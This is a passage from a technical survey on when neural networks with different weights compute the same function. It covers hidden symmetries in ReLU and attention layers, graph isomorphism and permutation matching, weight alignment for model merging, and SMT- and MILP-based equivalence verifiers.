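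f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t).

Where x₁ + t is positive, the two t's cancel. Where it is not, x₁ is at most 1 and both formulas give 0. There is another symmetry too, because ReLU(x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(−x₂):

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

The table shows the sum inside the outer ReLU for all three versions.

| Input | Original | Shifted, t = 2 | Flipped | Output |
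|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 | 5 − 1 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 0 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −2) | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

Permutation and rescaling cannot produce either change, because they never move the line on which a unit switches. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call all other symmetries "hidden symmetries" and describe several other causes in deep networks. If two units in consecutive layers are never on at the same time, the weight between them has no effect. A later layer can also flatten detail that earlier layers created. If all the relevant outputs of a layer lie in a flat subspace, the hyperplane of a unit in the next layer can rotate around that subspace without changing the function.

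### How often hidden symmetries occur

In 2020 Rolnick and Kording gave conditions under which a ReLU network has no hidden symmetries. Their method relies on the way a later unit's crease bends where it crosses an earlier unit's crease. For instance, the outer unit of f switches along x₁ = 1 when x₂ is negative and along x₁ = 1 + x₂ when x₂ is positive. From the bend at (1, 0), we can infer that a first-layer unit switches on the line x₂ = 0. The crease never meets the line x₁ = 0, which is why that line can move.

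Rolnick and Kording can reconstruct all of a network's weights from its function, up to permutation and rescaling, if the creases of every pair of units in adjacent layers cross and some technical conditions hold.

Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that if no layer is wider than the one before it, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for networks in which no hidden layer is narrower than the input. A set with positive volume can still be a small share of all weight settings, so Grigsby and colleagues also estimated what share of randomly initialised networks have no hidden symmetries.

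Their measure is the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function. It is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because rescaling a unit changes its weights but not the function. They estimated it by computing how the output at many random inputs responds to each weight and counting the independent responses. They did this for 5,000 random weight settings per architecture. In each architecture, the input dimension equals the number of units in each hidden layer. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum.

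| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Hidden symmetries became more common with depth and less common as the input and hidden layers widened together. With the number of inputs fixed at five, wider hidden layers slightly reduced the share.

These figures are only a proxy for identifiability. Random inputs can miss small regions where a weight matters, which makes the estimate of the functional dimension too low. Even a network with the maximum dimension can have a symmetry between separate weight settings, such as the flip in the example.

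The causes are also unclear. For many architectures, the estimated dimensions clustered at values one width apart. An always-off unit would lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never on together would lower it by one. Neither matches the observed spacing, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect that flattening by later layers or outputs confined to a subspace could be responsible.

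### A polynomial-time test for two hidden layers

In May 2026 *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gave a complete list of symmetries for one class of networks with two hidden layers, along with a polynomial-time test for exact equivalence. The theorem has two conditions:

- **Bottleneck:** the first hidden layer has at most as many units as the network has inputs.
- **Genericity:** creases meet only as they would for typical weights, so that two lines in a plane may cross but three may not meet at one point. In addition, whichever hidden units we switch off, the product of the remaining weight matrices has the highest possible rank, meaning that it preserves as many independent directions as it can.

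Almost all weights meet the second condition. Together, the two conditions make the first-layer sums independent of one another, so the first layer can produce every combination of non-negative outputs. The signs of a second-layer unit's weights and bias then determine whether the unit is always on or always off. In the networks used in the coNP-completeness proof, the first layer has many more units than inputs, so only some combinations of first-layer outputs can occur, and the difficulty lies in finding out which ones.

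Under these conditions, with at least two first-layer units, the weights fail to be identifiable in exactly three cases:

- some second-layer unit has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it is always off
- some second-layer unit has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it is always on
- every second-layer unit has a positive weight from the same first-layer unit, negative weights from all others and a negative bias, so the second layer hides that unit's crease.

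If all signs are random and both hidden layers have five units, about 85% of weight settings are identifiable. With ten units each, about 99% are. These shares are much higher than Grigsby and colleagues' estimates for three hidden layers.

The equivalence test also covers weights that are not identifiable. It works as follows:

1. Remove second-layer units that are always off.
2. Check the signs to see whether each network hides a first-layer unit. If only one network does, the functions differ.
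3. If neither network does, match the first-layer units up to permutation and rescaling. If they don't match, the functions differ. If they do, compare the remaining layers as networks with one hidden layer and non-negative inputs, by checking their creases and their values on one region.
4. If both networks hide a unit, match all the other first-layer units and check whether a single shift t explains the remaining differences. If the second layer has only one unit, first account for flips by comparing the sides on which the matched units are on.

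As an example, we can compare f with

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2) − ReLU(−x₂) − 3).

The first unit is hidden in both networks. The other unit switches at the line x₂ = 0 in both, but it is on for positive x₂ in f and for negative x₂ in g. This flip changes the hidden unit's sum from x₁ to x₁ − x₂. The remaining difference is a shift of t = 2, which should change the outer bias from −1 to −3. The outer bias of g is −3, so the networks are exactly equivalent. If it were −2.9, the test would report a difference.

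The theorem assumes that inputs can take any real value. If inputs are restricted to a box, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, the first layer can't produce every combination of non-negative outputs, and a unit with weights of mixed signs may be always on or always off. The test could then report that two networks differ even though they agree on every allowed input.

It also cannot be extended to deeper networks by applying it to each pair of consecutive layers. For example, if a second-layer unit computes y = ReLU(1 − h), where h is a first-layer output, then y lies between 0 and 1 because h is never negative. A third-layer unit that computes ReLU(5 − y) is then always on, even though its weight and bias have different signs. The same paper uses this idea to construct networks with three hidden layers in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

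### Why both conditions matter

Without the genericity condition, the problem is coNP-hard even for bottleneck networks. The proof starts with a hard network that has too many first-layer units to be a bottleneck network, and adds inputs that the network ignores. For example, a network encoding a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses has 300 inputs and 2,400 first-layer units. Adding 2,100 unused inputs makes it a bottleneck network without making it easier to compare. The enlarged network isn't generic, because its first weight matrix has rank at most 300 instead of 2,400.

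Without the bottleneck condition, the problem is also coNP-hard, but the known proof uses non-generic weights. It is not known whether wide networks with generic weights are hard to compare, though *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* argues that they probably are. In the graph construction described earlier, the maxima for the two possible answers differ by at least 1, so small changes to the weights should preserve the answer. A proof would need a fast, deterministic way to turn any of these networks into a generic one, whose weights would have to avoid exponentially many coincidences.

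Many practical networks fail the bottleneck condition. The feedforward networks inside transformers, for instance, usually have several times as many hidden units as inputs.

### A complete set of rewriting rules

Zhang and Bölcskei cover many more networks, including deep ones with different numbers of layers, but their theorem does not provide a fast test. It uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values can be any number between 0 and 1. Its three operations are

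x ⊙ y = ReLU(x + y − 1), x ⊕ y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) and ¬x = 1 − x.

If x and y can only be 0 or 1, these are the AND, OR and NOT gates from the first section. Zhang and Bölcskei translate each network into a formula built from these operations and then rewrite the formula using the axioms of the logic. Some axioms are familiar, such as x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x. A less obvious one is

(x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x.

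Since x ⊙ ¬y = ReLU(x − y), the left side equals ReLU(x − y) + y and the right side equals ReLU(y − x) + x. Both equal the larger of x and y. The networks P and Q from the section on coNP-completeness also compute the larger of two inputs, but permutation and rescaling cannot turn one into the other. For inputs between 0 and 1, P simplifies to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and Q to ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, so applying the axiom once turns P into Q.

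The standard axioms are enough to connect any two equivalent networks with whole-number weights. Fractional and real weights need additional axioms for multiplication by a constant. The theorem also requires that each hidden unit be on for some inputs and off for others, that no two units in a layer do the same thing, and that each unit have a nonzero outgoing weight. The first requirement can be hard to check, because deciding whether a second-layer unit ever switches on is as hard as SAT.

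Completeness guarantees that a finite chain of steps connects every equivalent pair, but it does not determine which rule to apply next or how long the chain will be. Boolean formulas have rules that lead to a standard form when applied in any order, although that form can have 2ⁿ terms for n variables. Zhang and Bölcskei know of no such rules for ReLU networks. A program can list every chain that starts from the first network until the second appears, but it will never stop if the networks compute different functions. Searching for a counterexample at the same time ensures that the program stops, but gives no useful limit on its running time.

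A better search strategy could help with some pairs but probably not all, because short chains for every equivalent pair would imply NP = coNP. The intermediate steps also need not represent ReLU networks, so the chain may not be a series of gradual changes to a model.

### Attention layers

Attention layers have larger families of symmetries than ReLU layers. A head has four weight matrices, which compute queries, keys, values and outputs. If token vectors have length d and the head works with vectors of length k, each matrix has d rows and k columns. The score that position m gives to position n is

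xₘ W_Q W_Kᵀ xₙᵀ,

where xₘ and xₙ are the token vectors, written as rows, and ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Only the product W_Q W_Kᵀ matters, so for every invertible matrix A we can replace W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The product becomes W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and A cancels. The value and output matrices allow the same change with another invertible matrix B. For k = 128, A and B each contain 16,384 freely chosen numbers, subject only to being invertible. Reordering the heads does not change the function either, because the layer adds up their outputs.

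Tran and colleagues restate an earlier theorem that these are the only symmetries if all the matrices have rank k and no two heads have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ. A program can therefore compare two such layers by computing W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_Oᵀ for each head and checking whether the heads match in some order.

The theorem also covers layers that encode a token's position by adding a fixed vector to its embedding. Many current language models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. The score then contains W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R rotates pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on the distance between the two tokens. A generally no longer cancels, because R is between A and its inverse.

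In June 2026 Tran and colleagues characterised the remaining symmetries. A must now consist of 2 × 2 blocks of the form

(a, −b; b, a),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each block rotates and stretches one pair of coordinates, so it commutes with the position rotations. This leaves 128 free numbers for k = 128, compared with 16,384 before. B and the order of the heads remain free. The theorem again requires matrices of rank k and heads with different scoring rules, and it also excludes heads whose scoring matrix is zero at some distance. To compare two of these layers, a program can compute query–key products separately for each pair of coordinates, since the blocks cancel there.

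The characterisation covers one attention layer, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Some symmetries involve many layers. For example, in transformers that use RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, one can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and undo the rotation inside every layer. If the known symmetries turn one transformer's weights into another's, the two compute the same function. If they don't, the functions may still be the same, because there could be symmetries that nobody has listed.

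### Trained networks

These theorems do not establish that trained networks have generic weights. The exceptional weights have zero volume, so random initialisation from a continuous distribution almost certainly avoids them. But training does not draw weights at random, so it could favour the exceptions. Grigsby and colleagues measured only networks at initialisation and left training to future work. They expect the training loss to be flatter around weights with low functional dimension, because more small weight changes there leave the function unchanged. Other research suggests that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, favours flat regions. If both are right, training may favour weights with more hidden symmetries.

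Common engineering steps can also break the conditions. Pruning sets weights to 0, which can lower the rank of a matrix, and rounding weights to a few bits makes exact coincidences more likely. For a single attention layer, an auditor can check the conditions by computing a few ranks and products. The genericity condition for ReLU networks is harder to check because it covers all 2ⁿ selections of n hidden units.

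Even for generic weights, the theorems concern exact equality. Nearly equal functions do not force nearly equal weights. Consider

tanh(x) + tanh(1.0001x) and 101tanh(x) − 99tanh(1.0001x).

Neither network has a redundant unit, so Sussmann's theorem implies that they compute different functions. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.005, even though their outgoing weights differ by 100.

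## Matching permuted units, and graph isomorphism

The theorems on identifiable weights require conditions that are often hard to check. Deciding whether two sets of weights differ only in the order of their units is a narrower problem that requires none of these conditions. If they do, the reordering is a short certificate that the networks are equivalent. How hard it is to find depends on the number of hidden layers, ties between units, and whether the weights must match exactly.

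### Sorting the units

For a network with one hidden layer, we can write each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights in a single list. The inputs and outputs have a fixed order, so reordering the units changes the order of the lists but not their contents. A program can therefore sort each network's lists in dictionary order and check whether the two results match. Ties don't affect the result, because two units with the same list are interchangeable. Sorting 1,000 units takes roughly 10,000 comparisons.

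With more hidden layers, reordering one layer also rearranges the entries in the next layer's lists, so the lists are no longer directly comparable. But each unit keeps its bias when it moves. If all the biases in a layer are different, sorting by bias puts the units in a unique order. For the biases 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2, the second unit moves to the front together with its incoming and outgoing weights. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) uses this sort in a proof to get a canonical form, an arrangement that is the same for every reordering of a network.

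Weight settings in which two units share a bias have zero volume, but rounding makes such ties more likely. An 8-bit format has at most 256 values, so in a layer with 300 units, at least two must share a bias. Many language models have no biases in these layers, which is equivalent to all the units being tied.

If the program works forward from the inputs, as it does for the standard forms in the previous section, it resolves most ties by sorting units by incoming weights as well as bias.

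Other architectures restrict which reorderings are allowed. In *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023) represent a network as a graph whose nodes are units and whose edges carry the weights. They prove that any relabelling of the nodes that preserves the connections, node types and any weight sharing leaves the function unchanged. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, force several layers to use the same order. In a transformer, the vectors passed between layers therefore all share one order. A program can find this order by sorting the columns of the embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token.

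Sorting forward gets stuck only when two units in the same layer have the same bias and exactly the same incoming weights.

### How ties lead to graph isomorphism

Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether relabeling the nodes of one graph can make it identical to another. To relate this to matching units, suppose a network has one input x and two hidden layers. All biases are 0, and all weights from the input and to the output are 1. The weights between the hidden layers are 0 or 1, and we draw an edge between two units if the weight between them is 1. This gives a bipartite graph, meaning that its nodes form two groups and every edge joins a node in one group to a node in the other.

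Because all the other weights are equal, reordering either hidden layer only relabels the nodes on one side of the graph. So two such networks are reorderings of each other exactly when some isomorphism between their graphs maps each side to the corresponding side.

The function contains much less information than the graph. Every first-layer unit outputs ReLU(x), and a second-layer unit with d edges outputs d · ReLU(x). The network's output is the sum of these values,

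(number of edges) × ReLU(x).

Here are three networks with two units in each hidden layer. Each row of weights belongs to one second-layer unit.

| Rows of middle weights | Connections | Function |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (0, 0) | Both first-layer units feed one second-layer unit | 2ReLU(x) |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | Each first-layer unit feeds a different second-layer unit | 2ReLU(x) |
| (1, 0), (1, 0) | One first-layer unit feeds both second-layer units | 2ReLU(x) |

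No two of these networks are reorderings of each other. The first and last graphs would be isomorphic if we could swap the two sides of one of them, but reordering cannot move a unit to another layer.

Counting the edges at each unit is enough to distinguish these graphs, but not the following pair with four units in each layer:

- **One ring of eight:** (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1)
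- **Two rings of four:** (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1, 1)

Every unit has two edges in both graphs, and both networks compute 8ReLU(x).

The construction can encode any graph, not just bipartite ones. We use one first-layer unit for each node and one second-layer unit for each edge, and connect each edge's unit to the units for the two nodes it joins. Two graphs are isomorphic exactly when the resulting networks are reorderings of each other, so recognising reorderings is at least as hard as graph isomorphism. It is also no harder, because a network can be treated as a graph with numbers on its edges, and standard constructions translate such a graph into an ordinary one.

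A match between two networks thus proves that they are equivalent, but the absence of a match proves that they differ only if the weights are identifiable, as in the theorems of the previous section.

### Merging tied units

When proving equivalence, we can avoid graph isomorphism. Two units with the same bias and the same incoming weights always have the same output, so we can merge them and add their outgoing weights. Once we have merged all such units in the first layer, we can sort the remaining units by bias and incoming weights without ties. We then merge and sort the second layer, and continue to the output.

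This takes polynomial time and does not change the function. All reorderings of a network lead to the same merged network, so merging and sorting prove equivalence for every pair of networks that are reorderings of each other, and for some other pairs too. In both ring networks, the first layer merges into one unit with a weight of 2 to each of the four second-layer units. Those four then merge into one unit with outgoing weight 4, and both networks become 4ReLU(2ReLU(x)). The small networks in the table also require rescaling the units and removing those that always output 0.

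The original question still matters if someone wants to know whether one file of weights is a shuffled copy of another, for example in a dispute over stolen weights. Two networks can compute the same function without being shuffled copies of each other.

Dayan and colleagues found a similar gap between weights and functions in weight-space networks, which take another network's weights as input and predict properties such as its accuracy. Some of these pass messages along the edges of the input network's graph. They can distinguish two graphs only if colour refinement, also known as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, can. Colour refinement starts by colouring each node by its type, then repeatedly separates nodes of the same colour if they have different numbers of neighbours of any colour, until nothing changes. On the ring networks it never separates units within a layer, because they all have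 the same number of neighbours of each colour.

The proof by Dayan and colleagues uses two networks of this kind whose middle matrices, made of 0s and 1s, have different ranks (3 and 2 for the ring networks). Reordering rows and columns never changes a matrix's rank, so the two networks are not reorderings of each other, yet the standard designs of weight-space network cannot distinguish them. Dayan and colleagues also show that any two networks these designs cannot distinguish compute the same function, so this limitation affects only properties that depend on the weights themselves.

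### The difficulty of graph isomorphism

Graph isomorphism is in NP, because a relabelling that turns one graph into the other can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it or proved that it is NP-complete. In 2015 László Babai presented a quasi-polynomial algorithm, with a running time of about 2 to the power (log n)ᶜ for graphs with n nodes and some fixed c. Harald Helfgott found an error in the proof in 2017, which Babai repaired within days. Helfgott's analysis gives c = 3. When n increases from about a thousand to about a million, the exponent (log n)³ grows by a factor of eight, while the exponent of a 2ⁿ algorithm grows by a factor of a thousand.

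There is also strong evidence that the problem is not NP-complete. It comes from a method for proving that two graphs are not isomorphic, devised by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson in the 1980s, which works equally well for reorderings of networks. Suppose a prover with unlimited computing power wants to convince an auditor that networks A and B are not reorderings of each other. The auditor secretly picks one at random, shuffles its units at random and asks which one it was. The prover can always answer correctly if the claim is true. If it is false, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from A or B, so each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is less than one in a million.

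Nobody knows a comparable method for proving, in a fixed number of exchanges, that a formula is unsatisfiable. A theorem that Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 implies that if graph isomorphism were NP-complete, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. Most theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

Babai's algorithm also used to support the argument that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete. If it were, 3-SAT would have a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had refuted that hypothesis, so the argument can no longer rely on it. A quasi-polynomial algorithm for 3-SAT would still be a much stronger result than OpenAI's.

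The other AI results of 2026 do not seem to have changed the status of graph isomorphism. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, reported that in early October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues the results in computer science and related fields, has an entry on the complexity of Weisfeiler–Leman refinement but none on graph isomorphism itself.

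In practice, programs such as nauty, Traces and bliss can usually decide whether two graphs with thousands of nodes are isomorphic within seconds. They start with colour refinement. If some nodes still share a colour, they give one of them its own colour and refine again, going back to try other choices where necessary. They use any symmetries they find to skip equivalent choices. Neuen and Schweitzer proved that programs of this type need exponential time on some specially constructed graphs, but such graphs are rare in applications.

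### Permuting the inputs as well

So far the inputs have had a fixed order. Boolean isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two Boolean formulas compute the same function after some permutation of one formula's variables. For example, x AND NOT y is not equivalent to y AND NOT x, but swapping x and y turns one into the other. The same problem arises for neural networks when two models receive the same measurements in different orders and nobody has recorded which inputs correspond.

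Permuting the inputs brings graph isomorphism into the comparison of functions, even with one hidden layer. Give a network one input per node of a graph and one hidden unit per edge, and let it compute the sum of

ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1)

over all edges between nodes i and j. Each edge produces a crease along its own hyperplane, xᵢ + xⱼ = 1, so the function reveals the whole graph. Two of these networks compute the same function after some permutation of the inputs exactly when their graphs are isomorphic. Merging units no longer helps, because no two units are alike. The problem is still in NP for networks with one hidden layer. The permutation is a certificate, and the polynomial-time equivalence algorithm can check it.

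With two or more hidden layers, the problem is at least as hard as ordinary equivalence. Permuting the inputs of a network that always outputs 0 has no effect, so the reduction from unsatisfiability still works.

| Question | Answer with a known short certificate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Is one network a reordering of the other's units? | Yes | Same as graph isomorphism |
| Are two networks with at least two hidden layers exactly equivalent? | No | coNP-complete |
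| Are they exactly equivalent after some permutation of the inputs? | Neither | coNP-hard, and in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

Boolean isomorphism also lies between coNP and the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Agrawal and Thierauf proved in 1996 that it is not complete for the second level unless the hierarchy collapses.

### Finding the closest match

Sorting fails if the weights match only approximately, because a change of 0.001 in one bias can swap two units in the order. The alternative is to look for the reordering that brings one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, define the task as minimising

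‖v − k(v′)‖²,

where v and v′ are the lists of all weights and biases in the two networks and k is a reordering of units. This is the sum of the squared differences between matched weights. Reordering does not affect the sum of the squares of a network's weights, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the sum of the products of matched weights.

The best matching is easy to find for networks with one hidden layer. Each pair of units, one from each network, has a fixed score, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding weights and biases. Finding the pairing with the highest total score is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve in about n³ steps for n units.

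With two hidden layers, the score for pairing two second-layer units depends on how we have paired the first-layer units. Navon and colleagues point out that the matching problem is then NP-hard. We can prove this using the 0/1 networks from above. Suppose one network encodes a bipartite graph G with e edges, and the other encodes a graph whose only edges connect each of k nodes on one side to each of k nodes on the other. The sum of the products of matched middle weights is the number of edges the two graphs have in common. This number can reach k² exactly when G contains k nodes on one side that are each connected to the same k nodes on the other. If G does, the smallest squared distance is e − k², and otherwise it is larger. Deciding whether G contains such a group is known to be NP-complete.

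As with ε-equivalence, allowing approximate matches makes the problem harder. An algorithm that recognises exact matches can solve graph isomorphism, but one that always finds the closest match could solve every problem in NP.

### Git Re-Basin

In 2022 Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published Git Re-Basin, which includes a simple approximate method called weight matching. Gupta, Biggs and colleagues (2026), in *DeepWeightFlow*, summarise how it works:

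1. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
2. Find the best order for the chosen layer, which is now a linear assignment problem.
3. Move to another layer, and repeat until no layer changes.

No step can increase the distance, and there are finitely many orders, so the method eventually stops. But it can stop at a poor match. For example, two networks of the same form as before could have middle weights (2, 0), (0, 1) in the first and (1, 0), (0, 2) in the second. Swapping the units in both hidden layers turns the second network into the first.

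| Layers swapped in the second network | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| One | 10 |
| Both | 0 |

Starting from the original order, the method can improve the match only by first making it worse, so it stops immediately and misses an exact match. Merging and sorting would show that the two networks are equivalent. Accordingly, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) do not treat a failed search as evidence that no good permutation exists in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*.

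Activation matching avoids the dependence between layers. It runs both networks on the same data and pairs units with similar outputs, so each layer becomes a separate linear assignment problem. The result depends on the data used.

Researchers still use weight matching. Gupta and colleagues trained a model to generate the weights of new networks, and aligned its training examples with 100 iterations of weight matching. For vision transformers they used a related method, TransFusion, which reorders attention heads as well as the units inside them. Alignment helped with very large networks but made little difference for moderately sized ones.

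### Separately trained networks

Much of this research is about averaging the weights of two networks. Without matching their units, the average can be useless even if both networks compute the same function. Averaging the absolute-value network with its swapped copy gives both hidden units an incoming weight of 0, so the average always outputs 0. If we match the units first, the average is the original network.

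For trained networks, researchers measure the loss barrier. Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of a network's average error on a dataset. The barrier between networks A and B is the largest value of

ℓ(αA + (1 − α)B) − αℓ(A) − (1 − α)ℓ(B)

for α between 0 and 1. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that networks trained separately on the same data have almost no barrier between them once we reorder their units suitably. If this is right, ordinary training keeps finding essentially the same solution with the units in a different order.

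Navon and colleagues measured the barriers between separately trained image classifiers before and after weight matching, with mixed results. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 are collections of small photographs in ten classes. VGG11 is deeper than the other two networks.

| Network and data | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| Convolutional network, STL-10 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
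| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 1.27 | 1.56 |

Matching removed about 40% of the barrier at best and raised it for VGG11. Those networks may have no good permutation, or weight matching may have failed to find one. In other experiments, matching has nearly eliminated the barrier, mainly for very wide networks and those with layer normalisation.

Even a barrier of zero would not show that two networks are equivalent, because the loss is an average over a dataset. Two classifiers that are each right on 95% of the test images can disagree on 10% of them.

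Sharma and colleagues also showed that most of the evidence supports only a weak version of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks has its own permutation. The strong version requires each network to have a single ordering of its units that works with all the other networks at once. Without the strong version, someone comparing more than two models can't assume that B and C match each other just because both match A well. Among three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks became wider, which is some evidence for the strong version.

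They found more stability within training runs, where a permutation that matched two networks at the end of training also matched their earlier versions at each step. It even matched copies with the smallest weights removed. However, permutations computed from the initial weights did not reduce the barriers after training, because weight matching relies on large weights, which develop only during training.

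In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) tried to combine image classifiers that came from different pretraining runs and were then trained on different tasks. The combined models performed poorly even after matching. One cause was variance collapse, in which the combined network's units respond less strongly to differences between inputs. If two matched units have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, their average has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. A correlation of 0.4 therefore reduces the variance by 30%, and the reduction can build up from layer to layer. Rescaling and shifting each layer's outputs for each task improved the results considerably and added 0.4% more parameters for one vision transformer.

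Classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model were much easier to combine and needed no permutation, since fine-tuning usually keeps the units in the same order.

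## How far equivalence-checking programs get in practice

The hardness theorems concern the worst case, so performance on trained networks has to be measured. Current programs can prove ε-equivalence for many pairs of small networks with similar weights, usually on a limited region of inputs. They often find a counterexample within seconds, but trying to prove equivalence can take hours and may fail. Language models are far too large for current programs.

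### Encoding both networks as one problem

An SMT solver decides whether a set of conditions on numbers, joined by AND, OR and NOT, has a solution. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". To compare two networks, Eleftheriadis and colleagues give the solver

- equations that describe the first network
- equations that describe the second network, using the same input variables
- a condition that the outputs differ, either at all or by at least ε.

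Each weighted sum is a linear equation, and each ReLU is a choice between two cases. For example, the unit h₁ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1) from the first section becomes

z₁ = −2x₁ + x₂ + 1 AND ((z₁ ≥ 0 AND h₁ = z₁) OR (z₁ < 0 AND h₁ = 0)).

Any solution contains a counterexample. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the networks are equivalent.

Mixed-integer programming replaces each OR with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the conditions are

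h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force a ReLU unit's output h to equal its input z when the binary variable a is 1, and to equal 0 when a is 0. The solver can then maximise the difference between the two networks' outputs. MILPEquiv, a program from 2020, works this way. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, it did well on small instances, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLU units in total.

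Eleftheriadis and colleagues tested their SMT encoding in 2022 with the solver Z3 on a laptop, allowing ten minutes per comparison. They compared three kinds of network:

- **Bit strings:** classifiers that detect three consecutive 1s in a string of ten bits.
- **Digits:** classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each.
- **Steering:** a lane-keeping controller with six inputs, saved after 30, 35 and 40 passes through its training data.

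In the first two groups, each pair consisted of a network with one hidden layer and a network with two.

| Pairs | Exact equivalence | ε-equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 for bit strings | Counterexamples for all, within 1.2 seconds | ε = 10: 3 pairs proved equivalent in 48 to 531 seconds, no answer for 5 |
| 5 for digits | Counterexamples for all, within 45 seconds | ε = 10: counterexamples for all, within 2 minutes |
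| 3 for steering | Counterexamples for all, within 2 seconds | ε = 0.5: no answer for any pair |

The steering networks most resemble a model before and after fine-tuning. Their output ranges from −1.04 to 1.04, so a tolerance of 0.5 is about a quarter of the range. Even so, the solver could not determine within ten minutes whether five more training passes had changed the steering by that much. For the bit strings, running both networks on all 1,024 possible inputs would have been much faster than using the solver.

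Size alone did not stop the solver, which proved two identical copies of a network with 5.6 million parameters equivalent in about 25 minutes when run without a time limit. It probably helped that both copies have the same equations. Eleftheriadis and colleagues then changed one weight in a digit classifier with 7,960 parameters. The solver proved ε-equivalence in 30 seconds but timed out on top-1 equivalence. After they changed two weights, it timed out on every test.

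### Enumerating the linear pieces

A second method enumerates the regions on which both networks are affine, as described earlier for networks with few inputs. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* introduced a program for this called NNEquiv, which works as follows:

1. Start with the whole region of allowed inputs and go through the first network unit by unit. If a unit can be both on and off within a region, cut the region in two where the unit switches.
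2. Take each resulting region and go through the second network in the same way, cutting further where necessary.
3. On each final region, use linear programming to find the largest difference between the two affine outputs.

ReLU(x) and ReLU(1.01x) both switch at 0, which divides the interval from −1 to 1 into two regions. For negative x both outputs are 0, and for positive x they differ by 0.01x, so the largest difference is exactly 0.01, at x = 1.

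If the second unit is ReLU(1.01x + 0.001) instead, it switches at about −0.001, which creates a third region only 0.001 wide. Two networks with similar weights produce many such slivers, which increase the number of regions and can cause rounding errors in linear-programming solvers. NNEquiv therefore checks with exact fractions before it discards a region as empty.

The method is complete but can be slow. The first exact version of NNEquiv took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) for nine benchmark problems. Later versions replace some cuts with approximations. NNEquiv beat MILPEquiv on four of five ε-equivalence benchmarks, but its creators still recommended another method, differential verification, for networks that differ only by rounding.

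### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification takes advantage of similar weights, which is lost when each network is bounded separately. For example, if one network computes ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(1.01x), with x at most 1, their outputs differ by at most 0.01. The separate bounds are 0 to 1 and 0 to 1.01, which allow a difference of about 1 because they don't account for both networks receiving the same x.

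Instead, we can track bounds on the difference itself. The inputs are equal, so the difference starts at 0. The weighted sums x and 1.01x differ by at most 0.01. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.01.

For later layers, let h and h′ be the outputs of the previous layer in the two networks, and W and W′ the next weights. Then

Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

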